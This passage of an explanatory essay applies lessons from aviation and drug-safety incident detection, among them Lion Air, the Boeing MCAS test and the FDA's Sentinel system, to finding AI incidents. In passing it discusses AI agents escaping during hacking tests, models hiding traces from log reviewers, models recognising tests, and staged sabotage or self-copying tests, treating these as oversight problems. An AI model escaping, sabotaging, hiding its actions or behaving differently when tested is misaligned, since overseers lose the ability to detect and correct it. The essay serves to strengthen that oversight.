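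Protecting employees who report failures would help most when a single company decides whether anyone hears about them. In the earlier example, that left the regulator with a 6% chance of finding out. If 20 employees also know, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling him, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. The true figure would be lower, because colleagues who fear the same boss don't decide independently. Protection also doesn't help people report what they haven't understood. The Lion Air captain reported within hours, but his reports left out the most important facts.

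**Published exposure figures** would let outsiders calculate an incident rate, but the rate would be misleading if the company counted the wrong kind of use. Ten escapes work out to one in 10 million if the company divides by 100 million ordinary chats, but one in 5,000 if it divides by the 50,000 hacking tests in which the agents had a chance to escape.

**Active surveillance** doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. After a 2007 law required the FDA to monitor drugs actively, it built the Sentinel system with insurers and health care providers, who store their patients' records in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program, they run it on their own data, and they send back summaries. The FDA learns how many people took a drug and how many fell ill, usually without seeing anyone's records. AI developers could answer questions about their logs in the same way, without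 handing over users' conversations.

Airlines do something similar with flight data. Software checks recordings from ordinary flights and marks any flight that went outside set limits, for instance by approaching a runway too fast. The recorder on the Lion Air aircraft showed what the captain's reports left out, that the two angle sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees and that automatic commands were pushing the nose down. An analyst who had checked it that night could have seen the danger. But the aircraft was on the ground for only about seven hours, and airlines do not normally check recordings that fast. The software also finds only the patterns that someone has programmed it to look for.

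**Independent investigation** helps establish causes, which reports often leave unclear. KNKT's investigators found that a cockpit message meant to warn of disagreeing sensors did not work on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. They concluded that the missing message had kept the engineer from finding the fault. Pilots who didn't expect the message could not have reported that it was missing. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The agency would need a legal right to the logs, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine only the period that OpenAI's data covered. It would also need to publish interim findings, because thorough investigations are slow, and KNKT finished its report in October 2019, seven months after the Ethiopian crash.

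**Planting fake incidents** lets a company estimate how many real ones it misses. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into the images of some passengers' bags, and supervisors count how many the screeners catch. An AI company could put staged escapes into its logs without telling the reviewers. Suppose it plants 40 and the reviewers find 30, or 75%. If they also find 15 real escapes in the same period, there were probably about 20 real ones in total. If they find all of 60 planted escapes, they could still be missing up to 5% of similar ones, by the rule of three.

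The exercise's weakness is that the planted escapes may not be similar to real ones. Staff may plant the kind they already know how to spot, while a model trying to hide would leave fainter traces. The company's managers would also know about the exercise, so it can't test whether they would disclose a real escape. A regulator could check that by comparing the company's reports with what an inspector finds in the logs.

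**Deliberate testing** can reveal a failure that has no precursors in the incident record. Developers can put a model in a staged situation where it could sabotage its task or copy itself, and they can measure its ability to help with a weapon before anyone tries to build one. This method is weaker when models recognise tests, but it is the only one on this list that doesn't need something to go wrong in the world first.

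Boeing had such a test result. In late 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a flight simulator to respond to MCAS pushing the nose down. FAA guidance allows four seconds. He called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the test mentioned in at least six internal Boeing documents, and Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. FAA staff therefore lacked the most relevant evidence when they assumed in 2018 that one pilot in 100 would fail. If the test was a single trial with one pilot, its result was ten times as likely under a failure rate of one in ten as under a rate of one in 100. A duty to report dangerous test results as well as accidents would have given the FAA that evidence six years before the first crash.
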